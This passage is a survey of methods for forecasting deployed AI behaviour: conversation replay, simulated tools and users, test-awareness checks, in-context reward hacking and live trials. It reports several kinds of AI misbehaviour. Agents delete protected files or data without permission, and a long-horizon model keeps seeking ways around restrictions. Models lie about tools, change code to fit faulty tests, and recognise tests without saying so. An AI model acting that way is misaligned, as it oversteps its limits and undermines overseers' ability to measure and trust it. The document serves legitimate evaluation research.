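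The method also seems useful for finding new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release. This is one retrospective success with a fairly common behavior, so it is little evidence of how many rarer behaviors the search would miss.

### Separating the conversation from the machinery

A forecast can fail because the recorded conversations differ from the new model's conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the tools and settings of the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own real conversations after its release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

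$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X \to Y)} = \frac{r(X)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X \to Y)}$$

The middle fraction compares real use with a replay of the same model's conversations, so it measures the error in reproducing tools and settings. The last fraction compares results from the same model in the same simulation, differing only in the source of the prefixes.

Suppose the real rate is 12 per 100,000, the rate on the model's own prefixes is 8, and the rate on the old model's prefixes is 10. The simulation error is a factor of 12/8 = 1.5, and the prefix error is a factor of 10/8 = 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 10 is wrong by a factor of only 1.2. A forecast can therefore be close to the real rate even when both errors are larger.

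For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. For GPT-5.5 replaying its own conversations, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. But the improvements made it impossible to compare the new measurements with the old ones, so OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

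Only the prefix error reflects feedback, meaning the model's effect on its own conversations. Users in the old prefixes are responding to GPT-5.2, while users in GPT-5.4's own conversations are responding to GPT-5.4. Comparing the two captures this effect, which the replay leaves out.

It also captures everything else that changed in the meantime. GPT-5.2's conversations date from December and January, and GPT-5.4's from two weeks in March. News, school terms and changes to the product can all affect what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

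The factor of 2.5 is evidence that feedback did not change these rates tenfold between two similar models. The prefixes alone can't have tripled even emotional reliance relative to the forecast, though it could plausibly grow as user and model respond to each other. The factor does not measure feedback, however, and it isn't a strict upper limit either, since a change over time could have offset part of the model's own effect.

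OpenAI could narrow down the cause of the prefix error by comparing opening messages with later ones in data it already has. The first message in a conversation can't be a response to anything the model has written in that conversation. If the error is as large for opening messages as for later ones, it probably comes from changes over time, while a larger error for later messages would suggest feedback. Earlier conversations may also change how people open new ones, and this comparison would miss that feedback.

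Three features of the study make a small effect of feedback more likely.

- The successive models were similar, which keeps the error small by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' formula.
- The new model wrote only one reply per prefix, so errors that build on one another over several replies could not appear. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but Williams and colleagues give no figures.
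- They measured the outcomes between one and three weeks after release. Users who slowly learn to trust a model with harder tasks would hardly have affected the results.

Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a step change in what a model can do. If a new model can suddenly manage someone's bank account, people will give it tasks that no old prefix contains, and replaying more old conversations doesn't help.

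Replaying more conversations helps detect rare failures, but only up to a point. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Conversations from 2023

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

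The correlation between the forecasts and the models' real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. For three of these models, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

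A model's habits can show up even in old conversations that it had no part in. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes about as often as it had in real use, although people wrote those prefixes before the behavior existed.

WildChat is also a harder test of old prefixes than the switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, because the earlier replies come from much older models. The forecasts got worse but were still informative, which suggests that many kinds of misbehavior don't depend closely on which model wrote the earlier replies. However, about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so many prefixes include little or no text from the old model. The sample therefore provides little evidence about long conversations, where a model has more opportunity to influence the user.

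The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. People in 2023 mostly chatted with these models, so the dataset contains few situations in which a model could misuse a tool.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test with a grader that couldn't see this reasoning. The average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll ran a version of the test on more models and found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a grader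 that can't see the reasoning can hardly tell when a confident answer hides doubts.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times before it replies to the user. OpenAI can't just replay the recorded results, because the new model may run different commands. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI wants to forecast.

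Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could give the same response to the same command,
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run the new model's commands,
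- a searchable collection of commands and responses from other sessions,
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

This adds a reactive simulator to the replay test. The tools now respond to the new model's actions, but the user still doesn't.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge can't tell the two apart. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra.

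A simulated tool response can look real and still be wrong. Suppose that in the original session the agent fixed a bug in one file, and an outside payment service then accepted a test payment. The new model edits a different file, after which the real service would reject the payment. If the simulator copies the old confirmation, the session looks normal, and the judge can't tell that an error message should have appeared. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a missing error could hide the misbehavior the test is meant to detect.

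Running commands in a copy of the code solves this problem for programs that need nothing outside the copy, but not for outside services, because reading a service's current state doesn't show how it would react to a change. The original session also helps least when the new model acts differently from the recorded one.

The misbehavior rates are a more direct check than the judge. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as in the real sessions, with the difference just within the margin of error. But it probably repeated many of the same commands, so this is weak evidence about how accurately the simulated tools respond to new actions. Researchers could get stronger evidence by running new commands in both the simulator and a complete copy of the real system, then comparing the responses.

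Forecasts for coding agents have had some success. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found an increase of similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from employees' sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on GPT-5.5's sessions.

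### Does the model notice the test?

Real prefixes have the advantage of not looking like a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and judge whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% for every group of standard tests. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from users trying out the model or doing homework.

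The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about graders or oversight. They found such signs in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. The rate was 62% in tests for scheming and 76% in tests that tempt a model to cheat.

These results are good evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely recognized a replayed chat as a test. They don't apply to coding agents, which also encounter simulated tools. In September 2026, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replay 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions.

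OpenAI considers the realism score of 42.6% more informative than the comparison with the original sessions, because those sessions came from several models. This is not convincing, because the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and its often picking the wrong ending doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra noticed. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which also used language models to simulate tools, GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

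Whether a model recognizes the replay as a test matters because OpenAI used the replay to conclude that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Test awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a model could also recognize a test without writing it down, and this check would miss that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests without saying so, and OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

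## Simulated users and effects that build up during a long task

OpenAI's replay of recorded chats stops after one reply because no user is there to answer it. Testing an agent on a whole task requires someone to play the user, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. Most developers therefore use a user simulator, usually a language model, to play that part. The simulator can respond to what the agent does, but the test predicts real use only if the simulator responds as a person would.

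### A simulated customer and a final check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. The agent handles customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. This model receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

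In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The policy allows only one, and the correct result is the return. After the conversation, the agent passes only if a program finds that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

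Both models word their messages differently each time, so Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts only about 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would be about 2% ($0.61^8$). So GPT-4o was more reliable on some tasks than on others.

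Ordinary code runs the database, so it reacts to the agent exactly as programmed, but the simulated customer may not react as a real one would. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until they allowed only one outcome. This makes the grading objective, but it leaves out customers who don't know what they want.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026). Three people did each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

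The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Simulated customers gave more information at the start, wrote longer messages and were more polite. The table compares human customers with customers simulated by GPT-4o.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
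| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer repeated that it was wrong, but GPT-4o, in the same role, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

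Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six scores into a likeness index from 0 to 100. Four compare simulated and real customers' behavior, such as communication style and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with each kind of customer, and the sixth compares the customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a reasonable ceiling for a simulator.

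The fifth score matters more than the whole index for predicting success rates. It groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps between the success rates with simulated users and with real people. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 had the higher index (73.5 versus 71.2). Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was nearly as good a stand-in as another group of people, even though it behaved unnaturally.

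Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, this instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But it raised the share of uncertain messages from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants' judgments also differed from the results of the final database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. But participants may have caused some of these differences, because someone who forgets part of the instructions can be satisfied with a result that the check correctly rejects.

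### The same test in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues first changed only the simulated customer. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who compares two agents tested with different simulators could mistake this gap of nearly 9 percentage points for a difference between the agents.

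They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They had measured each task's difficulty by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100%. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

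The errors went in both directions. On tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

The underestimate on hard tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times out of five with a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33%, so some tasks at the 0% level probably failed every simulated run by chance. Chance can't easily explain the overestimate at the 60% level, because the average over all shop tasks was about 68%, so luck would more likely have made those tasks look too hard than too easy. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task can change the result.

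The agent also did much worse with some groups of people than with others, so a single simulated customer can't represent them all. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

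The two studies' findings are compatible, although they seem to conflict on hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty level, while the full test contains many more tasks that the agent usually completes. Overestimates on those tasks can outweigh underestimates on the few hardest ones, which would produce the overall inflation that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found. Both studies also found that simulated customers were too polite. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures with human customers to the customer, compared with 40% of failures with simulated customers.

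The overall success rates of 45% and 64% are not comparable, because the agents and tasks differed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model rated the role-play adequate, which may have removed some failures by confused customers. Each study tested only one agent with human participants, so the results show that simulators can give wrong estimates of how often an agent succeeds, but not whether they rank different agents in the wrong order.

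### Realistic manners and accurate results

Later work confirms that a simulator can seem human and still give the wrong success rate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from the March study. It ranked several simulators by how human they seemed and by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures, and the two rankings differed.

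Kantharuban and Mueller's own method converts a recorded conversation into a numerical description of the user's behavior, then into instructions for the simulator. It reproduced success rates and types of failure better than other persona-based methods. In one version, the description comes from the same conversation whose result the simulator is supposed to reproduce. They tried to remove information about the outcome but can't guarantee that none remained. A second version generates new users, so it is a fairer test of forecasting.

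Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as stopping too early, approving broken work or favoring one agent. Sets of checks from three earlier studies each caught five or six. None caught the favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' new checks caught all ten faults, but they had also designed the faults. When they compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

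### When a language model simulates the software

Some tests also use a language model to simulate the environment, because building a working copy of every shop, bank or calendar takes a lot of programming. The model must then keep track of what each action changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 400 actions in 167 small software environments. Each model was given the current state, the agent's action and the code that carries it out, and had to predict the program's response and every change to the stored data. The researchers compared its prediction with the result of running the code.

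| Number of changes to the data | Correct final state, range across seven models |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified when nothing should change but did badly when one action had several different effects. For example, returning a piece of equipment should update four fields and add an entry to a log, and models often left out such entries. Large changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, were sometimes easier because they were repetitive. Letting the models reason before answering hardly improved the overall results.

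Models also invented rules. When an action added three valid wildlife sightings, three models wrongly rejected them as having impossible latitudes, and a fourth called them duplicates although they were more than 11 days apart.

Strict scoring makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. In one case, a model identified all five changes but failed because a predicted time was 34 seconds off. Such a mistake would rarely matter to an agent. Values that depend on when an action runs appeared in about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures.

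More seriously, the simulator's response often looked right when the stored data were wrong. For four of the seven models, this happened in at least half the failures with three or more changes. Suppose an agent refunds an order, and the simulator confirms the refund but doesn't record it. The agent would fail a check of the final database because of the simulator's mistake, but would pass if the grader read only the conversation. If the agent looks up the order again and sees no refund, it may issue a second one, which would look like the agent's error.

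Liu, Hui and colleagues didn't measure how much such mistakes change an agent's score, but even a low error rate would matter in long tasks. If a simulator handled 95% of changes correctly and its errors were independent, it would complete a task of 20 changes without a mistake only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). The safest remedy is to keep the data in ordinary code, as τ-bench does. OpenAI's tool simulator follows the same principle when it runs commands in a copy of the code.

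### Agents that react to their own results

A short test can miss harmful behavior even if the simulator is perfect. An agent that sees the results of its earlier actions can change its behavior during a run, without retraining. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan and colleagues showed that such an agent can get better at its stated goal while doing more harm. They called this in-context reward hacking because the change comes from the text in the model's context.

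Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, write the condition as

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1)$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $\tau_t$ is the record of the first $t$ rounds, $R_h$ is how helpful the agent's work is, and $R_s$ is how safe it is.

Effects can build up during a long task in two ways. In output refinement, the agent keeps improving its output in response to feedback. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 write tweets and revise them for more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic as well as more engaging. In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan to get around an obstacle. For example, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

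Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment, using the same tweet topics and a set of simulated tool tasks.

| Model | Tweet series that grew more toxic | Tool tasks with unsafe behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity changed at random, about half of the series would grow more toxic, so the effect is clear for three of the models and small for GPT-3.5. A test that grades only the first tweet would miss the effect. However, GPT-3.5 judged the engagement, so the experiment doesn't show that real readers would have rewarded the toxic tweets.

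Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the agent lists possible risks, generates several candidates and keeps the safer ones. With GPT-4, this cut the share of tweet series that grew more toxic from 76% to 37% and the share of unsafe tool tasks from 22% to 7%. The drop in toxicity follows partly from the method's design, because it uses a toxicity classifier to choose among candidates.

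Pan and colleagues made three recommendations for tests:

- run more rounds of feedback, since harm may appear only after several revisions,
- include more kinds of feedback, such as competition between agents,
- add unusual events, such as error messages, that push the agent to change its plan.

The last recommendation is the easiest to follow, because a tester can add an error message to almost any simulated tool. If a language model simulates the environment, more rounds give the agent more time to react to its own results, but they also give the simulator more time to make mistakes. A tester should therefore read the runs in which harm appears late and check whether a false response from the simulator caused it.

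*COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which some test results were wrong. Even the latest models at the time often changed their code to fit the wrong results. Training on similar examples prevented only some of these cases.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong direction

Long runs can also go wrong even when the agent isn't pursuing any target too hard. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Asking a model to check its work didn't fully solve this. Showing it only the most recent steps helped a lot, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on anything earlier.

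This is a language-model version of the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analyzed, and replay tests don't reveal it for the same reason. A tester can measure it by giving the model two histories that differ only in whether they contain mistakes, then comparing the error rates on the next step.

The effect is probably weaker in current agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were just as vulnerable as small ones, but that letting a model reason before it answers removed the effect. It also found that when blocks of extra text were inserted into a long task, models lost count of their steps much more often than they got individual steps wrong. A test of single steps would also miss these counting errors.

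### Six months of vending machines

In business simulations, several of these effects can develop together. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine, with simulated supplier emails and customer purchases. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this to 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 180 simulated days. The agent's choices determine what it can learn, because it gets no sales data on products it doesn't stock.

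Each agent started with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 over three runs, ahead of a simple program with fixed inventory rules, which reached 211,000. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3, finished between 92,000 and 148,000.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some weren't selling, including one with 2,158 units already in the warehouse. A two-week test would not have shown this. Shi and colleagues caution that seasons and stock levels also changed, so slower growth doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

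Shi and colleagues fitted the simulator to real sales, then checked it against 67 real machines over eight weeks that they had left out of the fitting. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. For a single machine in a single week, the error averaged 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the previous month's average.

But the check replayed recorded shelves with fixed prices. Shi and colleagues chose the customers' sensitivity to price and did not validate it, which matters because agents set the prices. If a drink costs 6 yuan and sells for 10, the profit is 4. Raising the price to 11 makes the drink 20 to 28% less attractive in the simulator, depending on the location. If sales fell by the same proportion, the profit per original sale would be between 3.6 and 4.0 yuan. If real customers were half as sensitive as the least sensitive simulated ones,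 sales would fall by 11% and the profit would rise to about 4.5. An agent could therefore learn the wrong pricing strategy from a simulator that predicts total sales almost perfectly.

Customers in a real shop can also negotiate with the agent. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and employees talked it into giving discounts. A simulator that represents customers only by their purchases can't show whether an agent will give in to this kind of persuasion.

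Project Vend is one shop with an old model and unusually playful customers, so it doesn't measure how far business simulations are off in general. Measuring that would require running the same agent in a simulation and in a real business under similar conditions. The missing price response is easier to obtain, because the company that supplied the sales records could vary prices at random on some of its machines and put the measured response into the simulator.

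## Small live trials and what they miss

A company can run a live trial by varying prices at random on a few of its vending machines. It doesn't need a theory of how customers react, because it can observe real customers. But it observes their reaction only at the scale of the trial. If drinks cost more on just three machines, customers can walk to a cheaper one down the corridor. They couldn't do that if every machine charged more, so sales might fall by less than the trial suggested.

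### From a small footprint to a large one

Suppose a trading agent's trial orders each make up 0.1% of a stock's daily volume, and price impact costs them 0.021% per share on average. The developer wants to know the cost per share for orders ten times as large. Under the square-root law, it rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. It would rise by a factor of 10 if it were proportional to order size, and would not rise if it were the same for every order size.

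| Order as share of daily volume | Flat fee | Square root | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (the trial) | 0.021% | 0.021% | 0.021% |
| 1% | 0.021% | 0.067% | 0.211% |
| 10% | 0.021% | 0.211% | 2.108% |

All three rules fit the trial perfectly. If the agent's edge before impact is 0.20% and the square-root law holds, orders of 1% earn 0.13% per share. A developer who trusted the straight line would expect a small loss at that size and give up a profitable strategy. One who trusted the flat fee might place orders of 10%, expecting to earn 0.18% per share, and lose money.

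A second trial at a different size would help to choose between the rules. If orders four times as large cost twice as much per share, only the square-root rule fits. Smaller trials are safer, but noise makes the response harder to measure. Detecting the impact of 1% orders takes about 1,600 daily orders, and for orders of 0.1% it would take about 16,000.

Some of an agent's effects on its environment don't appear in a small trial at all. Suppose a customer-service agent passes 5% of its conversations to human staff, who have time for 40 such cases a day. In a trial with 100 conversations a day, the staff receive 5 cases and answer them all the same day. With 1,000 conversations a day, they receive 50, so the backlog grows by 10 a day and 300 customers are waiting after a month. Some of them will probably write to the agent again, adding more conversations. A lasting backlog forms only above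 800 conversations a day, so no curve fitted to the trial's waiting times would predict it.

The developer could still have predicted it by recording how many cases the conversations produced. At five cases per 100 conversations, a capacity of 40 cases is reached at 800 conversations. Similarly, a trial of the route app with 100 users adds one minute to road A, so a developer can calculate that A becomes slower than B above 1,000 users. A trial should therefore record how much of each shared resource the agent uses, even while the outcomes look fine. This doesn't help if the threshold depends on other people's beliefs, because nobody can measure, for example, how close a dealer is to noticing that the same buyer comes back every Monday.

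### When two systems learn from each other

Many live trials are A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigns users to the old system or the new one and compares the average results. The comparison is valid only if one group's results don't depend on what the other group receives. This dependence is called interference. In a test of a route app, for example, drivers who follow the app free up road space for those who don't.

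Two recommenders in an A/B test can interfere with each other even if their users never meet, because platforms usually retrain both systems on everyone's clicks. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

Suppose a video site's old recommender shows only videos already known to do well, while the new one also tries out recent videos. Before any learning, the old system gets 24 clicks per 100 visits and the new one gets 20, because some of its experiments fail. But the experiments produce useful data, so learning adds 10 clicks per 100 visits if all the data come from the new system and 2 if they all come from the old one. Either system can learn from the other's data.

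Released to everyone, the new system would get 30 clicks and the old one 26. In an A/B test with half the users in each group, both systems learn from the same mixture, which adds 6 clicks to each. The new system gets 26 and the old one gets 30, so the test picks the wrong system. In the model that Brennan and colleagues use, the bias in this case is

$$\gamma_0 - \gamma_1$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the benefit of data from the old system and $\gamma_1$ the benefit of data from the new one. Here it is $2 - 10 = -8$, which turns a true advantage of 4 clicks into an apparent disadvantage of 4.

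A smaller trial has the same problem. With 1% of users on the new system, the measured difference is still −4. The new system gets only about 22 clicks, instead of the 30 it would get after a full release, because nearly all its data come from the old system.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias on a large industrial recommender. In a 25% trial, the platform boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries without the boost if their viewing habits overlapped strongly with those of boosted countries. The shared system probably learned which recent items people like from the boosted countries' data. If countries with similar tastes had instead been following the same trend for other reasons, the correlation between overlap and recent viewing should also have appeared among the boosted countries, but there it was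 near zero. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

### Three ways to separate the groups

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that limit how much each system learns from the other's data.

- Cluster-randomized: the platform assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one system. Most of the data that matter to a user then come from people with the same system. The estimate is less precise, because there are fewer independent units, and some data still cross between clusters.
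- Data-diverted: the platform assigns individual users, but each system learns only from its own users. Each then has less data than it would after a full release, which may hurt one system more than the other.
- Co-diverted: the platform splits the items as well as the users, and users see only the items in their own half. Each system then has less data and a smaller catalog, so the developer has to assume some rule for how performance grows with catalog size.

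The table applies the three designs to the video site. It assumes that a quarter of the useful data crosses between clusters, and that a full catalog accounts for 6 of the new system's clicks and 4 of the old system's.

| Design | New system | Old system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release of each system (the truth) | 30 | 26 | +4 |
| Ordinary A/B test | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| Cluster-randomized | 29 | 27 | +2 |
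| Data-diverted | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Co-diverted | 22 | 23 | −1 |

All three designs come closer to the truth than the ordinary test, but which comes closest depends on the numbers used. Brennan and colleagues also ran a simulation modeled on that of Chaney and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items. In it, the co-diverted design reduced the bias most and clustering least. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users accepted a system's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. Clustering, however, did not add a new bias in the opposite direction, as smaller datasets and catalogs can.

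Data diversion works less well when the groups are unequal, because a new system with 1% of the users learns from 1% of the data. One solution is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else on the old system and out of the analysis. Both groups' systems then learn from similarly small amounts of data. Separate training also means storing and updating two copies of each model, which is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

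### When the ordinary comparison is still right

A company often needs to know which system is better, not by how much. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study when an ordinary A/B test with pooled data correctly identifies the better system. They model a recommender as a program that repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality, such as cleaning companies that customers rate after each visit. The program can explore by trying a company with few ratings, or exploit by choosing the one with the best ratings so far. Its regret is the total satisfaction that customers lose compared with always getting the best company.

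The greedy algorithm always chooses the company with the best ratings so far. If the best company gets a poor first rating, the algorithm may never choose it again, so on average its regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. In an A/B test where the greedy algorithm shares data with one that keeps exploring, the exploring algorithm tries the best company again, its ratings recover, and the greedy algorithm switches to it. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The test therefore favors the greedy algorithm, even though it would do far worse on its own.

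If one system is worse because it explores too much, the test identifies the better one. Suppose a system keeps trying unfamiliar companies long after it has enough ratings. Pooling gives it data it doesn't need, and its customers are still sent to unfamiliar companies more often than necessary. Li and colleagues prove that the test gets this case right for two standard families of algorithms.

A developer doesn't know which system is worse, or why. Li and colleagues suggest a check that uses the gradual increases in traffic many platforms already make. If moving more users to the system that looks better lowers the average result across all users, the other system is probably better. On the video site, the old system looks better at an even split, where the whole site averages 28 clicks per 100 visits. When the site moves 90% of users to the old system, that system still looks 4 clicks better,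 but the site's average falls to 26.4.

The check compares different periods, so a seasonal fall in clicks could trigger it by mistake. The theory also assumes that each option's quality is fixed, so it doesn't cover users who tire of a video after seeing it every day.

### OpenAI's internal trial and a public benchmark

Small live trials are most useful when a single copy of the agent is enough to cause the failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a trial, in which the company gave a limited internal group access to a model that can work on one problem for very long periods, and monitored it. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. Previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Tests designed for shorter tasks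 give a model little time to do that.

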